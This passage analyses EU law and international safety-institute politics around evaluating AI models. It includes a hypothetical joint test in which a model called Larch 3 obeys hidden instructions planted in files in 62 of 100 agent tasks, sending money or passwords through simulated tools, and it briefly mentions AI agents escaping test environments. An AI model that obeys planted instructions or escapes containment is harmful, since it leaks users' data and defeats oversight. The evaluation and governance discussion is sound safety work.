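The Commission could not order Larch to reduce a systemic risk on the basis of this result alone. The concern behind such an order must come from an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92", the article on the Office's own evaluations. A research exercise by three members of the Network doesn't meet that condition.

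There are also scientific reasons for caution. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues counted an agent as failing if it refused an innocent request outright, just as they did if it obeyed the hidden instruction. Partly obeying was also a failure. They calculated the pass rate by a simple formula:

pass rate = tasks that the human reviewers passed / all tasks

Under these rules, Larch 3 would pass 30 of 100 tasks. A reader could easily conclude that hidden instructions had fooled it in the other 70, when it had obeyed them in only 62. The scoring makes sense for researchers who want an assistant to be both safe and useful, but a regulator investigating a security weakness would need separate figures for obeying and refusing.

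That exercise also used simulated tools, so an agent could "send" money or passwords without anything leaving the test environment. This protected the public but made the test less realistic, because in a real office an email filter might have stopped the message. Larch could also argue that the version it hosts for paying customers scans files for suspicious instructions, and that the institutes tested the downloaded model without this protection.

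Seah and colleagues wrote that results and capabilities were "not the primary focus" of their exercise, because methods for testing agents were still new. Larch's lawyers would probably quote a similar sentence if it appeared in the report on Larch 3.

### Must the Office run its own evaluation?

Under the European Commission's current text of Article 92, the Office "may" evaluate a model, so it doesn't have to. To check Larch's compliance, the Office would first have to ask the company for information, but it could investigate a systemic risk without doing so.

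The evaluation could closely resemble the joint test. Since Larch 3 is open-weight, the Office could run the same 100 tasks on its own computers without asking Larch for access. Its staff would have less work to do because they would already know from the joint test how to run the tasks and which scoring problems to fix.

The Office would need Larch's cooperation to test the hosted version. It could begin with a structured dialogue about the company's internal testing and safeguards, then demand access if the answers were unsatisfactory.

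### Larch's right to be heard

Before the European Commission could fine Larch, the company would have the right to see the evidence and reply. Under the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026, a small group of outside lawyers and technical experts working for Larch would normally see the full file without redactions, on condition that they didn't show it to the company.

If another member, such as UK AISI, voluntarily gave the Commission its logs for use in the proceedings, the rules would treat it as having agreed that Larch's side might see them. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, if disclosure would do more harm than good. The rules also exclude from disclosure the confidential information and correspondence of "other competent authorities", but it's unclear whether a foreign institute without regulatory powers counts as one.

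Larch's experts could use the logs to challenge the test. They might find the eight refusals, or show that the human reviewers disagreed about some tasks or that a newer version ignores the hidden line. The Commission could close the case and reopen it later, for instance if Larch had given misleading information or the model's systemic risks had changed significantly. An institute that publishes a research paper doesn't have to give the developer any of these rights, although it can ask for comments.

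### What the AI Office can do in the Network

The Office can still cooperate by helping to design the 100 tasks, deciding how to score them, and running them on any model it can legally obtain. None of this requires confidential information or commits the Office to a particular view of Larch.

The Office can also learn from other members' results. Thurnherr and colleagues compared the Office with UK AISI and suggested that UK AISI could develop new methods while the Office worked on standardising them and fitting them into regulation. They thought UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be especially useful to the Office, and to companies trying to show that they comply with the AI Act.

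Thurnherr and colleagues also proposed that the two bodies recognise each other's evaluations. The Office could do this in part. If UK AISI had already tested Larch 3 thoroughly, the Office could use the results to decide whether the model deserved closer attention. But it couldn't use UK AISI's evaluation in place of its own when Article 92 requires one.

The Office has the most influence when it adds a good method to the EU's own rules. Suppose the members agree that a prompt injection test should report obedience and refusals separately. The AI Act tells the Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice, and to support updates to those codes as new standards emerge. The Office could propose adding this reporting method to the next version of the Code. The Office and the AI Board would then have to assess whether the revised Code was adequate.

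A Network method could also become part of a European technical standard. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. However, Christoph pointed out in February 2026 that Europe's standards bodies were working mainly on high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models. The AI Office could therefore probably add a Network method to the Code more quickly, although following the Code doesn't create the same presumption.

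### What it cannot do

Larch might offer the three institutes access to its next, unreleased model if the AI Office promised not to use the results against it. The Office couldn't credibly make that promise. Even if its staff kept quiet, a company that builds products on the model could file a complaint, and a national authority could ask the Commission to use its powers. If the institutes published the results, the Scientific Panel could also cite them in an alert. The Commission can choose which cases to pursue, but that is different from agreeing in advance to ignore any test result.

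The Act offers companies some protection from fines in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes run by national authorities where companies try out AI systems before putting them on the market. According to the Council of the European Union's text, authorities may not fine a company for breaching the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Lawmakers therefore accepted that companies may need this protection to experiment openly with a regulator, but they wrote no equivalent rule for joint tests in the Network.

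The Office also can't treat the Network's guidance as law. Larch wouldn't be in breach merely because it used a different method from the one that members recommend. But providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the Office might cite a Network document as evidence of good practice at the time. Larch could reply with evidence that its own method was at least as good.

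The Office also can't bargain over enforcement with other members. Canada couldn't, for example, offer to translate the next set of tasks in exchange for lenient treatment of Larch. The Act does allow the Commission to negotiate safeguards with Larch itself. Political pressure from outside the Network may still influence the EU's choices. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act in the name of competitiveness, and that the US has increasingly treated European technology rules as a trade issue.

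Passing on confidential files, such as internal test logs from Larch, would be difficult too. Article 78 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and the integrity of its investigations, and to delete data it no longer needs for the original purpose. The article's exchange clause lets the Commission share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, but mentions no other type of foreign body. UK AISI, CAISI and most of the other institutes outside the EU aren't regulators, so on a plain reading the clause doesn't cover them. The Network's mission statement isn't a confidentiality arrangement either. Another paragraph of the article preserves the Commission's existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation".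 The Office could probably use that paragraph to warn the other members about hidden instructions, but it is a weak basis for sending them Larch's logs. Larch would remain free to send the logs to UK AISI itself.

Information can therefore move into the AI Office more easily than out of it. UK AISI can tell the Office about a problem if its agreement with the developer allows this, but the Office may be unable to do the same for UK AISI. An institute that had shared several findings and received little in return might reasonably start to share less.

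### Does a regulator make the others less candid?

That imbalance is part of a broader argument against having a regulator in the Network. Suppose Larch finds that its next model obeys hidden instructions even more often than the last. If Larch expects only help from UK AISI, it has a good reason to ask for a test. But if it thinks the AI Office will hear about the result, it may delay the test until it has fixed the model, or allow the test only if UK AISI agrees not to share the results.

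UK AISI would then face a similar choice, because it depends on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models. A developer that received a legal request soon after a Network meeting might suspect UK AISI was the source. UK AISI could avoid this problem by discussing only general methods at the meeting. Nobody would have broken a rule, but the members would learn less about the models.

Thurnherr and colleagues came close to this argument in 2025, though they did not say that companies would hide problems for fear of a fine. They advised officials to keep in mind that UK AISI handles companies' confidential information and that the AI Office is a regulator. They also recommended that the two work separately on evaluations that require sensitive information or privileged access to models, because information becomes harder to protect as more people receive it.

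Members can improve their methods without using anyone's confidential information. To test whether a scoring rule confuses disobedience with refusal, for example, they can use any downloadable model that sometimes obeys and sometimes refuses. They can also leave out the developer's name, because they are evaluating the test rather than the model.

Seah and colleagues' exercise supports this reply. The report calls the two models in the fraud and leaks strand, one closed and one open-weight, Model A and Model B, so the members could compare languages and marking methods without publicly blaming a company. These labels hide a developer's identity from readers of the report, but not necessarily from the regulator that helped to write it. To hide it from the AI Office as well, another member would have to run the model alone and remove identifying details from the logs before sharing them.

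The reply is also less convincing for the most sensitive work. Institutes can't learn everything about testing unreleased models by testing released ones, especially if the new models are much more capable. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons can themselves contain dangerous information. Studying a closed model's internal activity requires access that developers give to few outsiders. A regulator's presence is therefore unlikely to affect the Network's published work on methods much, but it could matter if members wanted to pool results from unreleased models.

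EU law reduces one of the developers' worries by requiring the Commission to protect their secrets. *Recital 167* of the AI Act describes confidentiality as a basis for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. But this duty only protects Larch from leaks to its competitors, not from the Commission itself.

### What happened with Claude Mythos

The closest real test of the candour argument took place outside the Network. In spring 2026, UK AISI got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the Commission did not. This is consistent with developers trusting an institute more than a regulator, but there were other possible explanations.

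Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with as little risk of leaks and as little bureaucracy as possible. In his view, UK AISI had a "proven track record", while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". An inexperienced institute without legal powers might have had the same difficulty getting access.

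Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can't enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can. Yet according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the BSI's talks with Anthropic had given it insight into how the model worked but no direct access for testing. Enforcement powers over the model therefore can't be the only reason European bodies were left out.

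OpenAI's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the argument. It offered the Commission access to its own cyber model during the same period, even though it knew that the Commission would soon have the power to fine it. The offer shows that a company may see an advantage in working with a regulator, such as a better relationship before enforcement begins or a favourable contrast with a competitor, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would be equally open about a serious weakness.

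On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give access to a different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, which doesn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models. This fits the candour argument, but ENISA was also a natural choice because Mythos had caused concern mainly for its hacking abilities.

The plan then ran into a US government export ban, which had nothing to do with candour. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that the invitation had not led to access after the ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). An institute without legal powers could have faced the same ban.

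The Commission also used its future powers as leverage. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once those powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Decoder reported that he had earlier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for access. After enforcement began, TNW reported that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the Commission's new powers helped ENISA get access.

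Legal power may partly make up for any loss of trust, but it can't replace trust completely. The Commission has to specify what information it wants, so it must already know enough to ask for it. Larch might hand over every log listed in a formal request without mentioning an informal experiment in which its model did something much worse. It might have told a trusted tester about that experiment in conversation.

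### The timing of the joint tests

The Network's tests can't settle the argument because the members ran them too early. Even the last exercise, in July 2025, came just before the duties for general-purpose models began that August. Its full report appeared in early 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission couldn't yet fine companies. Developers and institutes therefore had less reason to hold back than they do now.

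The choice of models reduced the risk further. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 came out before the duties began, so the transition period until August 2027 applies and even a very bad result could not yet have led to a fine for breaching those duties. The tests show that a future enforcer could work with safety institutes on models that were already available, but not how the members would behave if a result could lead to a case within weeks.

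The lack of a fourth exercise isn't evidence that the AI Office's powers had a chilling effect. No source attributes it to those powers, and the members spent much of the following year on guidance. Funding, political changes or a preference for writing guidance could also explain it.

Experience from other industries is of limited help. Christoph wants the AI Act to create a cycle like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where incident databases help testers update their methods. This is a reason to connect incident reports with evaluations, but it doesn't address the candour argument, which is about whether companies report incidents at all.

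A joint test of a closed model released after August 2025, with the AI Office among the testers, would be more informative. It would be especially useful to know whether the developer gave the Office the same access as UK AISI, and whether UK AISI shared its complete logs or only its conclusions.

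## How have the other members regarded the EU's presence?

The other members have worked with the AI Office on tests and guidance but have said little about the Office in public, and none has objected to the Commission's seat in any known statement about the Network. The United States praised its partnership with the Office in 2024 and has criticised EU regulation since 2025, but not the Commission's membership. Outside analysts have written more about the Office than the members have, and mostly treat it as a suitable partner.

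### The United Kingdom

The UK has the closest documented working relationship with the AI Office. The two coordinated the Joint Statement, and in July 2025 they ran cybersecurity tests with Australia. UK AISI led the tests, so it presumably had some say in who ran the models, and it worked with a body that would soon enforce the AI Act. However, the models were openly available, so UK AISI didn't have to trust the Office with any developer's secrets.

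British officials have said much less about the Office. When the UK government announced its new role as the Network's coordinator, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of "bringing nations together on evaluation and research". Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, promised to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests. Neither mentioned the AI Office or its legal powers. In its account of the 2026 Seoul meeting, UK AISI called all the members "Institutes", including the AI Office, without noting how it differs from the others.

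The UK has worked with the AI Office without publicly objecting that it both tests and enforces. The UK keeps its own testers out of enforcement, and UK AISI's mission, as Thurnherr and colleagues quote it, is to "equip governments with empirical understanding of AI safety". But the UK's choice for its own institute doesn't show what it thinks of the EU's.

### Four levels of engagement

The most detailed proposal for relations between UK AISI and the AI Office is a policy brief by Thurnherr and colleagues, published in Oxford in March 2025. It describes four levels of engagement and suggests which tasks suit each. Its eight authors are researchers from outside both bodies, several of whom specialise in EU policy, so the brief isn't evidence of the British government's views.

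| Level | What the two bodies would do | When it is suitable | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Solve a problem together | The information isn't sensitive, and neither body can solve the problem alone or joint work is faster | Standards, preparation for AI summits, joint tests, exchanges of researchers |
| Coordination | Adapt their separate work so that it fits together | Security risks are low and the two have different strengths | Developing, running and interpreting evaluations |
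| Communication | Inform each other without expecting the other to change course | Both benefit from the same evidence, and it isn't sensitive | Risk monitoring and incident reporting |
| Separation | Work independently | The information is confidential, joint work costs too much or priorities differ | Tests of unreleased models for national security threats, exploratory research on future trends |

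These assignments are less strict than they look, because the paper also lists options at several levels for the same task. For evaluations, it suggests joint tests of models already in use (collaboration), an agreement on who tests which system (coordination), shared tools (communication) and independent tests where the work requires sensitive information or special access (separation). The Network's three exercises fit the collaboration option.

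The levels can be hard to apply, for example in incident reporting. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and entered another company's computers, the AI Office might treat this as an incident that the developer must report by law, while UK AISI might treat it as a security finding. Thurnherr and colleagues expected such differences in definition and proposed a guide to help each side interpret the other's reports, as well as a common register of incidents.

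Yet the brief recommended monitoring highly sensitive incidents separately, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The agent escapes that prompted the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 would probably fall into that category. Under this scheme, the two bodies might therefore share the least about the incidents they most needed to understand.

Thurnherr and colleagues also recommended a memorandum of understanding between UK AISI and the AI Office as a starting point for coordination. UK AISI already had such agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts, but it is unclear whether it has since signed one with the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues thought the joint testing they recommended could begin once the Office had its technical unit in place, and the two bodies ran tests together within four months.

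### The American welcome in 2024

Among the other members, the United States made the warmest public comments about the AI Office. NIST reported that Laurie Locascio, then its director, said at the technical dialogue in Washington on 11 July 2024 that the meeting "highlights the strength of our partnership". Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department that includes the AI Office, said that the cooperation strengthened mutual trust. The AI Act entered into force three weeks later, so American officials would have known that the AI Office was about to become a regulator.

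Officials usually praise each other in joint press releases, so the topics of the dialogue are more informative than the praise. The officials discussed the labelling of AI-generated content, government computing facilities and AI for societal good, particularly weather modelling. Experts from the US weather and energy authorities took part, as did the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. None of these topics required a company to reveal a weakness in an unreleased model, so the dialogue did not test whether the US institute would share such information with a regulator.

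The US institute worked more closely with UK AISI than with the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the US and UK institutes had tested a model together before its release, while the AI Office's contact with the Americans consisted mainly of technical dialogues and the Network's launch. The difference may reflect the Office's regulatory role, but it also arose because the Office had not yet evaluated any models and so had less to contribute to a joint test.

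At the launch in San Francisco, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the American institute was "not in the business of stifling innovation" (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). She was defending her own institute, and her quoted remarks don't compare it with the AI Office. The article also mentions that Google and Meta had criticised the AI Act, but doesn't attribute this criticism to any member of the Network.

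Jackson also wrote that the members would have to show progress by the Paris summit before they could discuss regulation. If this were correct, the members would have expected from the start that the Network would move into regulation, the AI Office's field. But the mission statement sets no such condition, and the Network's later announcements concern testing methods.

### CAISI and foreign regulation

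The American position changed under the Trump administration. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Most of CAISI's tasks in the statement are technical. It is to write voluntary guidelines, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its diplomatic task is to represent American interests abroad and, in the words of the U.S. Department of Commerce, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

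The statement does not name the EU or the Network, but the EU is an obvious target because the AI Act imposes duties on the American companies that make many of the most capable models. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the US government, so an American developer that considered an AI Office request excessive could complain to CAISI, whose staff meet the Office's staff in the Network.

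That task could lead CAISI to oppose the AI Office in the Network, for example by resisting a recommended test that would be expensive for American companies if the Office later required it. But it also gives CAISI a reason to want the Office there. According to NIST, the areas of consensus from the San Diego meeting reflect many of CAISI's efforts. If the AI Office used those methods to check compliance, American companies would face European tests based partly on American work. NIST doesn't give this as a reason for taking part, so the motive is an inference.

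### Why did the US miss the third joint test?

The US was the only member that did not take part in the third exercise. The Network published the results on 17 July 2025, six weeks after Lutnick's statement. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine participants but does not explain the US absence.

The US was probably not avoiding the AI Office, although the timing of its absence might suggest so. By staying away, it also missed the chance to work with eight other members, including the UK and Japan. It had contributed analysis to the February 2025 exercise, in which the Commission also took part, and CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December. The reorganisation of the American institute is at least as plausible an explanation. The absence is therefore weak evidence that the US was less committed to the joint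 tests, and even weaker evidence that it objected to the Commission.

### American objections to EU rules

Since 2025, American officials have offered to cooperate with the EU on AI while complaining about its regulation. In April 2026, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said that his country "would love Europe to partner with us" in competing with China on AI. He added that Europe had to stop punishing the companies that supply data centres and hardware, according to The Star's *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'* (2026).

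The article mentions billions of euros in EU fines on American companies, but these were for breaking competition and online content rules, not the AI Act.

At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina in early September 2026, the US presented the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. Applied literally, this advice would have prevented the EU from setting up the AI Office as a regulator, but it has no direct bearing on whether an existing regulator may join a technical network.

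Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied that the EU and the US often end up addressing similar concerns, although American safeguards tend to come from state laws and court cases. She told Axios (*EU tech chief*, 2026) that the EU was also developing a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access. The US already had a voluntary framework under which officials could examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the administration had reviewed his company's Astra model under that framework.

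Both governments therefore want to examine unreleased models. They disagree mainly about whether the law should require companies to cooperate, which leaves room for joint work on the tests. However, in her quoted remarks, Virkkunen said that the EU was discussing access with its G7 partners, and she didn't mention the Network. Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea aren't members of the G7, so they wouldn't regularly take part in those discussions.

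Later that month, Puzder said in Riga that he would argue for the EU to work with the US on AI. But he added that Washington would not let others regulate American platforms and companies so heavily that the US could no longer outpace China. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Politico Europe, doesn't link either remark to the Network.

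Puzder's limit applies to regulation, so CAISI can respect it and still compare testing methods with the AI Office. Regulation and technical cooperation could become harder to separate if the Commission fined a large American developer. The US might then reduce that cooperation, although none of these officials is reported to have threatened to do so.

### The six members outside Europe and the US

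Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea have no known public position on whether a regulator belongs in the Network. Their joint work with the AI Office offers some clues, but most of it also involved other members.

Australia has worked with the AI Office most directly, as one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. In its account of the tests, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed the EU among "AI Safety Institutes and government mandated offices". This neutral wording comes from the mission statement and doesn't single out the AI Office for praise or criticism.

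Canada, Kenya and South Korea only helped to analyse the results of those tests. Canada's article on what evaluators should publish refers readers to the AI Office, which is a small sign that Canadian officials considered the Office competent on a technical question.

Singapore and South Korea have since run their own test, an example of closer cooperation between two members. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how their institutes gave AI agents 12 routine tasks, such as helping a new employee get started, and looked for five kinds of data leak. For instance, an agent might fail to recognise that a password is sensitive, or send internal information to someone outside the company.

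The two institutes were following up the Network's third exercise, which found that agents struggled to handle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. Each contributed its own scenarios, tools and scoring criteria. The AI Office wasn't involved, but its absence is not a sign that the two institutes avoided it, since they had worked together on the third exercise's fraud and leaks strand, where the Office had no recorded task.

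The Office may have separate agreements with some of these six members. The governments concerned would normally announce such an agreement themselves, so one could exist without appearing in the Network's publications.

### Is the AI Office an awkward fit?

Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2024, discussed the AI Office alongside the safety institutes without treating its regulatory role as a problem. She wanted the future members to develop common measures of risk and bring their work to international standards bodies. She noted that experts had not agreed on the difference between "frontier", "advanced" and "general-purpose" models.

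That disagreement over terms matters more to the AI Office than to the institutes. An institute can use whichever term suits its research, but the AI Act gives "general-purpose AI model" a legal meaning. If the Network published guidance for testing "advanced AI", the Office would have to work out how far the guidance applied to models covered by the Act.

Adan and colleagues present the AI Office as an unusual case, using it as their example of a member that ran tests designed by others. They are concerned that it lacked influence over the tests, but they don't argue that a regulator should stay out of the Network. Their definition of independent evaluation gives some support to including one. Under that definition, evaluators must be able to reach and publish their findings without undue influence from the companies they assess or from whoever supplies their computers and model access.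 They must also be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time.

An institute that relies on voluntary access may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, because the developer could refuse access to its next model. Adan and colleagues describe similar pressure on researchers who depend on the industry's computing resources. The AI Office has less reason to worry about a developer's reaction, because the Commission can now demand access. This is an advantage to weigh against the argument that a regulator's presence makes companies and other members less candid.

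However, legal powers don't remove every source of bias. Once the Commission has publicly accused a company of breaking the rules, the AI Office may prefer a test that supports the accusation. Adan and colleagues' framework focuses on dependence on developers and suppliers, so it doesn't cover a regulator's interest in winning its own case. Other members could reduce this risk by helping to choose the test before anyone knows the result.

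### Would a separate EU institute solve the problem?

The EU could instead have set up an institute without enforcement duties and given it the seat in the Network. A developer might be more willing to show such an institute an unreleased model, and UK AISI might share more of its logs with it.

Thurnherr and colleagues treated the AI Office as UK AISI's natural counterpart and did not propose a separate institute. Their four levels already allow the Office to stay out of confidential tests. Under this approach, the EU needs no new organisation, but the Office still misses the most sensitive findings.

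A separate institute would also need legal protection for its information, because developers would have little reason to trust it more than the AI Office if the Commission could obtain its files on request. But that protection might leave the EU's regulator unaware of a serious risk that another EU body had already found. The institute would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the AI Office, which has had difficulty hiring.

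France's institute already provides part of what a separate EU body would offer. But it answers to one government, so the other 26 member states can't assume that it will test in their languages or investigate the risks that concern them most.

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has called for an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Calea Europeană reported. His proposal goes much further than a non-regulatory EU institute, and it would not settle whether the AI Office or another body should represent the EU in technical work.

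### What can silence show?

Every founding member endorsed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which lists the European Commission among the participants, so each accepted the Commission's seat at least formally. A member with doubts might still have endorsed the text because it wanted the Network to succeed or didn't want a public dispute with the EU.

The Network's official announcements are unlikely to reveal disagreements among members. Their dispute in July 2025 over the Network's name, for example, became public only because a South Korean official mentioned it in an interview. Members could have expressed reservations about the AI Office in the same private meetings.

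How much a member's silence reveals depends on how likely it would be to speak up. Let *p* be the probability, before considering its silence, that the member privately objects to the Commission's seat. Let *s* be the probability that a member with such an objection would express it publicly. If the member has said nothing, the probability that it objects is:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

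Suppose there is a 20% chance that a member objects to the EU's presence. The member's silence lowers that chance to about 18% if an objecting member would speak publicly 10% of the time, and to about 7% if it would do so 70% of the time. These invented numbers illustrate why silence can be stronger evidence of no objection from one government than from another.

By this reasoning, American silence is the most informative, because US officials have criticised European regulation in public several times and would probably be less reluctant than most to question the Commission's membership. Even so, they may consider the Network too minor to argue about, or value it as a way to influence the AI Office's methods. The other governments have been more restrained about EU regulation, at least in their statements on the Network, so their silence is weaker evidence that they are content with the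 arrangement.
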